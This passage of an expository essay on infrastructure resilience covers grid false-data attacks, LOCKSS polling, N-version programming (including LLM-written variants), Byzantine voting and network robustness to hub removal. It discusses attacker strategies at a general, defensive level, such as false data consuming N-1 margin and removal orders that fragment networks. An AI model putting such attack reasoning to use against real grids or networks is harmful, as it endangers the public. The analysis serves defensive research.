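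A targeted attack is still more dangerous than a random one. Even with the first area protected, it costs $115 million, compared with an average of about $31 million for a random attack. Defence saves more against a targeted attack because the potential losses are larger and the defender can predict where it will fall.

The comparison reverses when the sites are similar in value. In an invented data set of such sites, defensibility was 2.5% against the targeting attacker and 5.9% against the random one, because the targeting attacker moved to another site worth nearly as much. Earlier work by Bier suggested that hardening even a significant part of a power grid might not greatly reduce the damage from an intelligent attack.

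These figures concern hardening and don't directly measure the effect of spare copies. Bier and Gutfraind add up the values of separate sites, none of which can take over from another. If losing each redundant copy does separate harm, the second data set is the closer match, because such copies are similar in value by design. If one surviving copy is enough, the sum no longer applies, and a single copy that the attacker could not destroy would keep the service running.

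### False measurements on an N-1 secure grid

The N-1 criterion requires a power grid to keep spare capacity for accidents. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested whether that capacity also hinders an attacker who falsifies the grid's measurements. They simulated a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 nodes and 3,210 lines and transformers. As in the attacks Zhou and colleagues simulated, the false data misstated demand so that the control centre would unknowingly overload a chosen line or transformer. Demand appeared to move between places while the total stayed the same.

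Earlier studies had found that such attacks could cause overloads, but many used a simplified model of how the control centre responds. Chu and colleagues added two routines that modern control centres run. One simulates the loss of each major line or transformer, and the other finds the cheapest pattern of generation that would keep the grid within its limits after any of those losses. Attacks designed for the simplified model then failed. In one example, the target was a transformer carrying 77% of its rated power. The simplified model put it at its limit, so false data that made it look less loaded would lead the control centre to send more power through it. In the fuller simulation, the transformer was already below its limit, so the control centre had no reason to change anything in response to the false data, and the actual flow stayed the same.

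Chu and colleagues next gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control centre's procedures. They targeted the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers, and found no attack that overloaded any of them while the grid was intact, even when the false data could misstate local demand by 90%.

The attacker did better against a grid that had already lost a component. Twenty-five lines and transformers would each reach at least 90% of their limits after the loss of a particular component. The false data could push 8 of the 25 over their limits, but only if that loss happened. Most of the overloads were below 10%, and a line with a small overload takes time to heat up and disconnect, which gives operators a chance to correct the problem.

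The attacker would also need access to much of the grid. One attack that misstated local demand by no more than 10% required control of measurements at more than 800 nodes, almost half the system. Smaller distortions are harder to detect, but they required control of a larger part of the grid.

The study covers one synthetic grid with constant demand, and only attacks that aim to overload lines or transformers. Its search method sometimes missed the strongest attack, so 8 out of 25 may be too low. The false data did some harm even without an outage, because the control centre saw a grid that met the N-1 criterion when the real one no longer did.

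Zhou and colleagues found worse outcomes on smaller test grids because their attacker also disabled a line physically. The two findings are compatible, since N-1 operation leaves enough spare capacity to lose one component, and false data can secretly use up that capacity. Nothing overloads until a component fails, but an attacker who can cause the failure does not have to wait for an accident. Chu and colleagues remark that someone with that ability might disable several lines and not bother with false data. The spare capacity meant that false data alone was no longer enough to cause an overload, though a combined attack was still possible.

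### Library copies that repair each other

LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a system that libraries use to preserve electronic journals. Each library keeps its own copy on inexpensive computers, which regularly check their copies against one another. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues) describes a version designed to withstand attackers who try to block these checks long enough for ordinary storage errors to ruin the collection. About 80 libraries were using LOCKSS at the time.

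A check works like an opinion poll:

1. About every three months, a library's computer invites a random sample of the other libraries that hold the same material. It needs at least 10 votes and invites about twice that many.
2. It sends each voter a fresh random number. The voter combines the number with its own copy and calculates a series of short digital fingerprints, one for each successive block of the material.
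3. The first computer calculates what the fingerprints should be if the voter's copy matches its own, and compares the results.
4. If a large majority agrees, the copy passes. If a large majority disagrees, the computer treats its own copy as damaged and fetches a replacement for the faulty block from one of the voters that disagreed. If the vote is split, it alerts a human operator.

A library can therefore repair a damaged copy as long as it can reach enough healthy ones. An attacker has to cut off most of the libraries at once and keep them cut off, because any library that regains contact can resume its checks.

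Giuli and colleagues simulated 100 libraries over two years, with a deliberately high rate of storage errors. In the larger of their simulated collections, about one copy in 1,900 was damaged at a typical moment without an attack. That rose to about one in 340 when an attack cut all communication between the libraries for six months at a time, with 30 days of recovery in between.

This result depends on the polling rules as well as the number of copies. In an earlier version of LOCKSS, about 50 malicious participants could stop a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing its material by abusing the polling rules that every participant followed. The newer version limits how often each library considers requests, gives priority to participants that have returned past favours, and makes anyone who requests a vote do a demanding calculation first. It also collects votes one at a time over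 several weeks, so a library does not need many others to be free at once.

The simulation assumes that honest libraries run the software correctly throughout. A flaw that let an intruder take over every library's computer would correspond to s in the N-copy model. The polls would offer no protection once most of the voters were corrupt.

### When attacks become cheap

The main objection to deterrence by cost is that costs can fall, for instance if AI systems take over work that now needs skilled people. Suppose success is worth 100 units to an attacker, each copy costs 5 units to attack, and the attacker must strike all the copies at once, with the usual 0.5 chance of success against each. With two copies, the expected profit is 25 − 10 = 15 units. With three, it is 12.5 − 15 = −2.5 units, so an attacker who cares about profit gives up. If the cost per copy drops to 0.1 units, the owner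 needs eight copies to make the attack unprofitable. Deterrence therefore holds up fairly well in this example, since a fiftyfold fall in cost less than triples the number of copies needed.

This protection depends on the success rate against each copy staying at 0.5, but attacks that take few resources are easy to repeat. If an attacker can make three independent attempts on each copy, with no repairs in between, the chance of bringing down a given copy rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of bringing down all four rises from 6% to 59%.

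A shared flaw is a bigger problem for deterrence. If s is 0.1, an attacker can expect to gain 10 units from searching for the flaw, regardless of how many copies there are, so adding copies won't deter a search that costs less than that. Cost also doesn't deter an attacker who has a large budget and puts no limit on what success is worth.

LOCKSS is a partial answer, because its limits on requests do not depend on how much effort an attack takes. When Giuli and colleagues simulated an attacker with unlimited computing power, the honest libraries had to do about two and a half times as much work per successful poll, but the share of damaged copies barely rose. Libraries can ignore excess requests because a check that finishes weeks late does little harm. A control centre that has to assess a live grid every 15 or 30 minutes can tolerate much less delay.

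## The case for difference and separation instead of more copies

However many copies an owner buys, the risk stays above s, the probability that the attacker has found one flaw that opens every copy. People who favour diversity and separation try to reduce s, so they care less about the number of backups than about how much the backups have in common.

### Three grades of difference

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three grades of effort by the best result each can achieve. All three affect the covariance in the joint-failure formula.

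| Grade | What the designer does | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Keeps causes of failure from reaching both backups, with separate sites, power supplies or programming teams | Covariance of zero |
| Forced diversity | Builds the backups differently, for example with different algorithms, so that the same event affects them differently | Negative covariance |
| Tailored diversity | Picks backups whose known weaknesses complement each other | Covariance so negative that the two never fail together |

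Separation rarely reduces the covariance to zero, because some shared influence always remains. Two programs in separate buildings still receive the same inputs, and that alone tends to make the covariance positive. Forced diversity can lower it, but nobody can reliably predict by how much. Tailored diversity, such as pairing a hardware unit that works best in heat with one that works best in cold, requires the designer to know where the weak points are.

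How well a measure protects depends on the threat. Distance between two servers keeps one fire from destroying both, but it doesn't help against a flaw in the software they share. Against a small gang, distance can do more than separate the risks, because people sent to one site can't attack the other at the same time. Distant sites can also share a weakness, as when the cables to both follow one route.

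A weaker component can be the better partner if it is tailored to cover the first one's weaknesses. Suppose a network faces two equally common types of attack, and its owner already has intrusion detector A and is choosing a second. Detector B misses the same share of attacks as A, while detector C misses more on average.

| Detector or pair | Type 1 missed | Type 2 missed | Average missed |
|---|---|---|---|
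| A alone, or B alone | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| C alone | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| A and B together | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| A and C together | 5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |

The pairs' figures assume that misses are independent within each type of attack. C is the better choice both against a random mix of attacks and against an attacker who uses only the type that the pair handles worst (5% versus 9%). Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to publish results for each type of attack. Most published tests gave only an average over some mixture, but attackers choose the real mixture.

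### An attacker who needs two weaknesses

In the example with 100 conditions, two backups with different weak points never failed together, because only one condition occurred at a time. A real attacker may be able to cause two at once, for instance by sending each backup the input that crashes it. The remaining protection depends on what the attacker can learn during the attack.

If the backups share one weak point, an attacker who tries the 100 conditions in random order finds it after about 51 attempts on average. If the weak points differ and the attacker can see each backup fail, finding both takes only about 67 attempts. But if the attacker can see only whether the whole service has stopped, they have to try the conditions in pairs. There are 4,950 pairs, so the search takes about 2,475 attempts on average.

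Using backups that differ from one another therefore helps far more when the owner hides partial failures and repairs them quickly. Hiding failures does little if anyone can buy the equipment, because the attacker can buy a copy of each backup and test them separately.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Hard inputs make separately written programs fail together, as the joint-failure formula implies. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the size of the effect in a 1985 model, which Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, use as a basis for their own experiments. The model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that a given way of working might produce. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two separately written programs are two independent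 draws, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) θ(x)² = Q² + Var(θ)

where Q is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that a tenth of programs fail on each of the rest. A typical program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but here the rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This happens even though neither program was copied from the other, because if the first fails, the input must be a hard one, and the second then has a one in ten chance of failing too.

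Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that work in different ways, such as in different programming languages. Each way of working has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. The theoretical case for forced diversity is that this covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. It examined N-version programming, in which several separately written programs do the same job and the majority answer is used.

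Students at two American universities, nine at one and 18 at the other, each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. All 27 then ran on the same million random test cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

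Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and every common fault found in the preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought these faults were too subtle to blame on the specification.

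Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the one problem they tested, and they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. In their later figures, a group of three programs failed in about 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that an average group of three would have failed about once per million. Voting therefore removed most failures, but far more remained than independence would predict.

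The benefit is smaller against an attacker who knows one of the inputs on which eight programs fail. That input defeats 30% of the single programs and 20% of the possible groups of three, since a group fails if it contains at least two of the eight. Voting therefore cuts the risk from this attacker by only a third, compared with a factor of about 17 for random inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

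Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said the students in the experiment had worked casually and the 200 acceptance tests were inadequate. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare.

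In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. The students had also tested their programs before submitting them, and these programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported failure rates.

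The reply is one party's account, but it cites stronger evidence from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The programmers had used a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, though sets of three programs again failed far less often than single programs (0.0002 against 0.006).

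Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent for software that must almost never fail. A tester would typically need about a billion trials to observe a joint failure that occurs once in a billion uses.

### Different operating systems

Owners rarely commission several versions of their own software, but they can often run the same program on several operating systems. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) cites work by Garcia and others, who compared the vulnerabilities of operating systems and found that mixing systems helps a service withstand intruders. Vogel and colleagues even say that a diverse set of operating systems can "share almost no bugs".

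Using different operating systems protects only against flaws in the operating system. If all the machines run the same application, they all share its flaws. Tanha, Hashim and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance*, favour different operating systems as a comparatively cheap form of diversity for grid control centres, but note that only a limited number exist.

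### Programs written by language models

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and several teams have tested whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and test software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

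| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Shared failures expected under independence, per million cases | 127 | 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents did better than the students but still shared mistakes. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

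Ron and colleagues still call the approach useful, because voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. An attacker would look instead at how many programs or groups had at least one input that defeated them, which was about 44% of single programs and 32% of groups of three. Voting eliminated most of the scattered failures but left the shared ones, which an attacker can trigger at will once somebody has found them.

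Combining different models improves redundancy more than rewording the prompt does. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions of a program achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Varying the prompt had almost no effect. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, and attackers often try such inputs first.

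Pairing a program written by a person with one written by a language model may be more reliable than pairing two programs from either source. Almeida and colleagues paired programs so that a pair failed only if both members did. The human programs came from an archive and were written before language models existed. The table shows how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program in two programming exercises. The last row is calculated from the single programs' failure rate.

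| Pair | "3n+1", single programs fail once in 10,000 tests | "Factovisors", single programs fail once in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In "3n+1", about 43% of the human programs failed each of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, but only 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. Human and model programs evidently tended to fail on different inputs, and in some groups the mixed pairs failed together even less often than they would have if their failures were independent. The advantage varies with the task. In "Factovisors", the mixed pairs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and in a third exercise the models' programs had a high failure rate on nearly every test, possibly because of details of the required output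 format.

### How four computers outvote one liar

Backups that vote need a way to reach correct agreement even when an attacker controls some of them and makes them send false messages. Methods for doing this are known as Byzantine fault tolerance. They require 3f + 1 machines in total to tolerate f hostile ones, but 2f + 1 are enough if machines can fail only by stopping.

The figure 3f + 1 follows from how long an honest machine can afford to wait:

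1. There are n machines, and up to f of them are hostile. Hostile machines may stay silent, so an honest one cannot insist on more than n − f votes, including its own, before it acts.
2. The missing votes may belong to honest machines with slow connections. In that case, up to f of the votes that did arrive may be lies.
3. Any two groups of n − f machines have at least n − 2f members in common.
4. An honest machine never votes for two contradictory decisions. If the two groups always share at least one honest member, they cannot approve contradictory decisions. This requires n − 2f to be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

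With f = 1, there are four machines and a decision needs three votes. Suppose machines A, B, C and D control a circuit breaker, and operators have sent two genuine commands, "open" and "close". The machines must agree which comes first. It is A's turn to propose the order, but an attacker controls A. A sends B a proposal with "open" first, and sends C and D a proposal with "close" first.

The machines now exchange the orders they received. "Close" has three votes, from A, C and D, while "open" has only two, from A and B, so "open" cannot win. If A had sent nothing to D, neither order would have reached three votes, and after a delay the others would have replaced A as leader. A further round of voting ensures that a decision survives a change of leader. The breaker acts once two machines send it the same instruction, because at least one of them must be uncompromised.

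Three machines would not be enough. B could not wait for more than two votes, since C might be the hostile one and never answer. B would then accept "open" based on its own vote and A's, while C accepted "close" in the same way.

### When one flaw captures more than f machines

The proof does not cover how an attacker gains control of a machine. As with the LOCKSS polls, voting offers no protection once an attacker has used a shared flaw to take over too many machines.

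A group of 3f + 1 machines can survive a flaw in any one program only if no program runs on more than f of them. Three programs could then cover at most 3f machines, so the owner needs at least four, whether the group has four machines or 40. Vogel and colleagues report that most current systems of this kind run the same program on every machine. Even Ethereum, a digital currency network that handles billions of dollars, has only a handful of independent versions of its software.

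Vogel and colleagues use language models to produce variants of an existing program one function at a time. Their system accepts a rewritten function only if it compiles, passes the tests, differs enough from the original in source code and machine code, and works alongside unmodified machines. Each successful rewrite costs less than ten cents. In one program, the models replaced up to 65% of the code. One model also removed a flaw that let a hostile machine impersonate others, without being told about it.

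Vogel and colleagues show that the variants are different and that they work, but acknowledge that their tests don't show that the variants fail independently. They calculate that a group can remain safe even if the rewriting introduces some shared faults. This calculation uses earlier estimates that attackers exploit only 1.3% or 3.7% of bugs. The safety margin shrinks if AI systems raise that share.

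### Clean restarts

Even if every machine is different, a patient intruder can capture them one after another. Proactive recovery defends against this. The owner restarts each machine from a clean copy of its software at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion, and may also change its cryptographic keys. The attacker then has to control more than f machines at the same time, and cannot capture them gradually over the years.

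Tanha and colleagues point out that the restarts have to outpace the intrusions. Suppose an intruder works on one machine at a time and needs ten days for each, while the owner restarts every machine once a week. The intruder loses the first machine before capturing the second. But an intruder who has found a flaw that all the machines share may need only minutes for each, which makes a weekly restart too slow.

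A clean copy has the same flaws as the old one, so the intruder can return the same way. Vogel and colleagues therefore suggest restarting each machine with a new variant, and their method produced up to seven distinct versions of a single function. A variant without the same flaw may make the intruder's knowledge out of date.

Restarts also require more machines. If one machine is restarting while another is hostile, the others can wait for only n − 2 votes, so the overlap argument requires six machines instead of four.

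### What difference costs

Every variant needs security updates and testing, and combinations of variants need testing too. In Vogel and colleagues' trials, some rewritten functions worked individually but, when combined on particular machines, stopped the group from replacing a failed leader. Vogel and colleagues recommend discarding all variants and generating new ones when programmers change a data structure that much of the program uses. This is practical when a variant costs a few cents, but much less so when a team of people has to write it.

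Each variant can also introduce its own flaw. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one design, and flaws in different designs are independent. The better choice between four identical machines and four different ones then depends on what the attacker wants.

| Attacker's aim | Machines needed | Four identical machines | Four different machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a service that any one machine can provide | All four | 5% | 0.0006% |
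| Defeat a vote that tolerates one liar | Any two | 5% | 1.4% |
| Steal a file stored on every machine | Any one | 5% | 19% |

Using different machines nearly quadruples the risk that a secret is stolen. Littlewood and Strigini mention a partial remedy called secret sharing, in which the owner splits the secret into pieces and chooses how many are needed to restore it. Anyone with fewer pieces learns nothing about the secret. If the four different machines hold one piece each and three are needed, the chance of theft falls to about 0.05%. But the owner loses the secret if two pieces are destroyed.

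### Dividing a budget between copies, difference and hardening

An owner can also spend the money making one design harder to break. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) models how to divide a budget between redundancy, diversity and hardening. In this model, the owner pays for each extra device, each new design brought into use, and each improvement in a design's security. An attacker who finds a flaw in a design captures every device of that design. To suppress an alarm, a stealthy attacker must capture all the devices that do the same job, or all those that supply them with data.

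Laszka and colleagues applied the model to the layout of a real water network in Kentucky. The simulated attacker contaminates the water and disables sensors and computers to delay the warning. The harm is the amount of contaminant residents drink before the warning reaches them. Combining extra devices, diversity and hardening reduced the risk much further than spending the same money on any one of them. The best plans relied mainly on diversity and hardening, and included extra devices only when the budget was larger. In a second example, with traffic lights, combining diversity and hardening was again better than either alone.

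These results depend on invented prices, which favour diversity in the water example. Suppose the owner has one design with a 25% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker finds. Hardening it until the chance falls to 6.25% costs another 128 units. Adding a second design with its own 25% chance costs about 13 units. A stealthy attacker then needs flaws in both designs, and the chance of that is also 6.25%.

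That comparison assumes, as Laszka and colleagues do, that flaws in different designs are independent. The experiments with separately written programs give good reason to doubt this. If the second design instead has a 50% chance of being compromised whenever the first is, the joint risk is 12.5%, and reaching that by hardening alone would cost 48 units. At these prices, the second design is still the better purchase, even though it provides a third less benefit than it would if flaws were independent.

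### Limits that no digital command can override

A sufficiently capable attacker may find a flaw in each of four different programs, even if the flaws are independent. If the chance of finding a usable flaw in each program rises from 5% to 50%, the chance of defeating all four rises from 0.0006% to about 6%. At 90%, it is 66%.

Steffenson, who manages a research portfolio at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that this kind of change is under way. The 2026 article cites Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Steffenson concludes that operators of critical infrastructure cannot rely on defeating attackers in the digital world, and should identify the functions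 that must not fail and engineer the most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach". The aim is to cap the damage an attack can do, however sophisticated it is, without disconnecting everything.

A spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler is a simple example. It opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, whatever the control computer commands. The valve can rust, and someone with access to the boiler can jam it, but a flaw in the computer's software does not affect it. The computer and the valve share almost nothing that a digital attack could exploit. A second computer, even one running different software, would be less separate from the first.

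Such devices usually limit harm without keeping the service running. Laszka and colleagues describe traffic lights whose hardware prevents an intruder from setting a combination of signals that could immediately cause collisions. The intruder can still cause severe congestion by changing the timing. A physical limit is also harder to adjust than software if the designer chose the wrong value or the system's needs change.

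Steffenson expects redesign to be more economical because it is a one-time investment, while the cost of digital defence keeps rising, but the article gives no figures for either. The case for redesign is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic and a simple device can prevent it, as with the boiler. It is weaker for purely informational services such as a payment network, where no spring or valve can separate fraudulent transfers from genuine ones.

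## Whether a few points hold a network together

An attacker can rarely strike every part of a system, so much depends on how many it needs to strike. Geer's claim that nobody can design a network to resist both random and targeted faults draws on research from around 2000, which found that some networks survive heavy random losses but break up when they lose their best-connected parts. The result holds for the mathematical models that produced it, but engineers dispute how well those models describe the internet and power grids.

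### Nodes, links and hubs

Network scientists model a system as nodes joined by links. In a power grid, the nodes are power stations and substations, and the links are the lines between them. Two nodes belong to the same cluster if some chain of links joins them. Removing nodes can disconnect groups of other nodes from the rest, so researchers track the size of the largest cluster. They also track the average path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

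In a random network, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so most nodes have close to the average number of links. In a scale-free network, most nodes have only a few links, but a few nodes, called hubs, have a great many. The share of nodes with k links is roughly proportional to 1/k^γ, with γ (gamma) usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, nodes with 200 links are about 300 times rarer than nodes with 20. In a random network with an average of four links per node, even a node with 20 would almost never occur.

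### Random and targeted removal

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared a random network with a scale-free one. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. The researchers removed nodes either at random or in order from most to least connected.

| Effect on average path length | 5% of nodes removed at random | Best-connected 5% removed |
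|---|---|---|
| Random network | Rises gradually | Rises by about as much |
| Scale-free network | Unchanged | Doubles |

Random removal does little harm to the scale-free network because it mostly hits small nodes that few routes pass through. To illustrate the importance of hubs, Albert and colleagues drew a random network and a scale-free network, each with 130 nodes. The five best-connected nodes linked directly to 27% of the nodes in the random network, but to more than 60% in the scale-free one.

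They found the same contrast in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Each node stood for a network under one management, such as an internet provider's. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. According to a 2002 review by Albert and Barabási, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, this network breaks apart after losing about the best-connected 3% of its nodes.

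Even these small percentages amount to many critical points. Three per cent of 6,209 is about 190 networks, and a large provider's network contains many routers at many sites. Five per cent of the model network is 500 nodes. The experiments show that hubs matter far out of proportion to their number, but they don't show that a small group of attackers could disable enough of them.

Albert and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation that large networks tolerate faults because their wiring is redundant. Their two model networks had the same number of links but responded differently, so the arrangement of links matters as well as the number. The 2002 review says its authors knew of no research measuring how much of a network's robustness comes from redundancy.

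### The threshold for random loss

A formula gives the share of nodes that a network can lose at random before its largest cluster breaks up. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived it for networks in which some nodes have more links than others but chance decides which nodes they link to. The reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. Follow a link to the node at its end. A node with k links is k times as likely to be there as a node with one link. The average number of links at the node reached is therefore κ (kappa), the mean of k² divided by the mean of k.
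2. One of these is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 links that lead onwards.
3. If a fraction f of all nodes has disappeared at random, each onward link has a probability of 1 − f of leading to a surviving node. Each node reached then leads to (1 − f)(κ − 1) others on average.
4. If that number is above 1, the cluster can keep growing until it contains a substantial share of the network. If it is below 1, every cluster stays small.

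The critical fraction fc is the value of f at which the number equals 1:

fc = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

For a random network, κ is the average number of links per node plus one, so fc is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 when the average is four. That network can lose up to three quarters of its nodes at random before its largest cluster breaks up.

Hubs push fc towards 1 because the formula squares each node's number of links. Suppose that 99% of nodes have three links and 1% have 103. The average is still four, but the mean of k² is 115, so κ is about 29 and fc is 0.96. In a scale-free network with γ below 3, κ keeps growing with the size of the network. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the internet, with more than a million nodes, would have to lose over 99% of them at random before it broke apart.

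The preprint by Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of 0.28 for the random network where the formula gives 0.75. *Nature* published the paper and printed an *Erratum* (2001) the following January. The 2002 review derives the formula and does not repeat the 0.28, so the formula is the safer guide.

### What happens when the hubs go

Cohen, Erez and colleagues extended their calculation to deliberate attack in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*. They pointed out that removing the hubs leaves only the nodes with fewer links, and that these nodes also lose any links they had to the hubs. This loss of links resembles random damage, so the formula still applies once both effects are taken into account.

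The next table applies this to three invented networks, all with an average of four links per node.

| Network | Random loss that breaks it up | After losing the best-connected 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | Holds, and can lose another 73% at random |
| 99% of nodes have 3 links, 1% have 103 | 96% | Holds, but can lose only another 33% at random |
| 99% of nodes have 2 links, 1% have 202 | 99% | Falls apart |

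In the third network, the hubs hold half the link ends. Removing them leaves an ordinary node with about one link on average, too few to sustain a large cluster. In the second network, an ordinary node keeps about 2.2 of its three links, so the network survives without its hubs. Both have the same number of links and tolerate more random damage than the random network does.

The second network resists both random loss and an attack on its hubs, so it is a counterexample to the strongest form of Geer's claim. For a given number of links, Barabási's textbook *Network Science* similarly recommends that a network have one large hub and that all the remaining nodes have equal numbers of links. If that number is high enough, the remaining nodes stay connected after the hub is lost.

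Reinforcing an existing network takes more links. The textbook's example has one hub and six outer nodes, each linked only to the hub, so destroying the hub isolates every other node. Joining the outer nodes in a ring keeps them connected if the hub is destroyed, but it doubles the links from six to 12. This is ordinary redundancy, and it works against an attacker because the new links do not depend on the hub.

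In *Robustness and Vulnerability of Scale-Free Random Graphs*, Bollobás and Riordan proved that a precise version of the scale-free model is much more robust to random damage than a classical random network with the same number of links, but more vulnerable to attack. The remaining dispute is over how large the difference is and whether real systems resemble the model.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

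A network can stay above the threshold and still be of little use. Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied a network with roughly the internet's reported distribution of links, in which many nodes have only one link, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*. When each node had a 50% chance of disappearing, only about 25% of the surviving nodes, or about an eighth of the original network, remained in the largest cluster. Above a failure rate of 90%, no large cluster remained.

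Messages also have to travel further as the threshold approaches. In a well-connected network, the average distance grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but near the threshold it grows with the square root. For 10,000 nodes, the logarithm to base 4 is about 7 and the square root is 100. Cohen and colleagues therefore expected an attack to make communication very inefficient before it broke up the largest cluster.

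Published thresholds for the internet differ a good deal, depending on the map and the method.

| Source | Basis | Random loss | Loss of the best connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Formula, for more than a million nodes | Over 99% | Not given |
| *Network Science* | Formula, for a map of 192,244 routers | 97% | Not given |
| *Network Science* | Estimate from an internet map | 92% | 16% |
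| Link and colleagues | Model with an internet-like distribution | 90% | Not given |
| *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* | Map of 6,209 providers' and other networks | No figure | 3% |

The figures for random loss are all high, but the two for targeted loss differ by a factor of five. In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume found that two maps of the internet's routers behaved very differently under attack. Researchers assemble such maps from partial measurements, which can distort the number of links a router appears to have.

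Magnien and colleagues accept the basic results but consider them "much less striking than generally thought". They tested an attack that removed nodes at random but spared those with only one link. In simulated scale-free networks of 100,000 nodes with γ = 2.5, this attack broke up the network after removing 20% or 29% of the nodes, depending on the version of the model. Much of the tolerance of random failure therefore comes from nodes with only one link, whose loss disconnects no other nodes. An attacker can do far better than chance by avoiding these nodes, without having to identify the hubs.

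Researchers have also counted the links that attacks destroy. Removing a hub destroys all its links, so an attack on 5% of the nodes may destroy a large share of the network's links. Attacks had to destroy about as many links to break up scale-free networks as random ones, so by this measure scale-free networks are no more fragile under attack. The right measure depends on whether a hub with 1,000 links is about as easy to disable as a node with two.

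Hubs can also back each other up. In networks of film actors and of people sharing files, Magnien and colleagues found that the best-connected nodes mostly had links to each other and to the same smaller nodes. In the file-sharing network, removing up to 20% of the nodes did about the same damage whether they were hubs or chosen at random. The share of nodes an attacker must remove to break up a network also varies. *Network Science* puts it at 4% for an email network, 20% for a power grid, 55% for actors and 76% for scientific citations.

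### Better orders of attack

All these attacks rank nodes by their number of links. Some other order would usually break up the network sooner, so the thresholds under attack are upper limits. No fast, exact method is known for finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up a network, so researchers look for good approximations.

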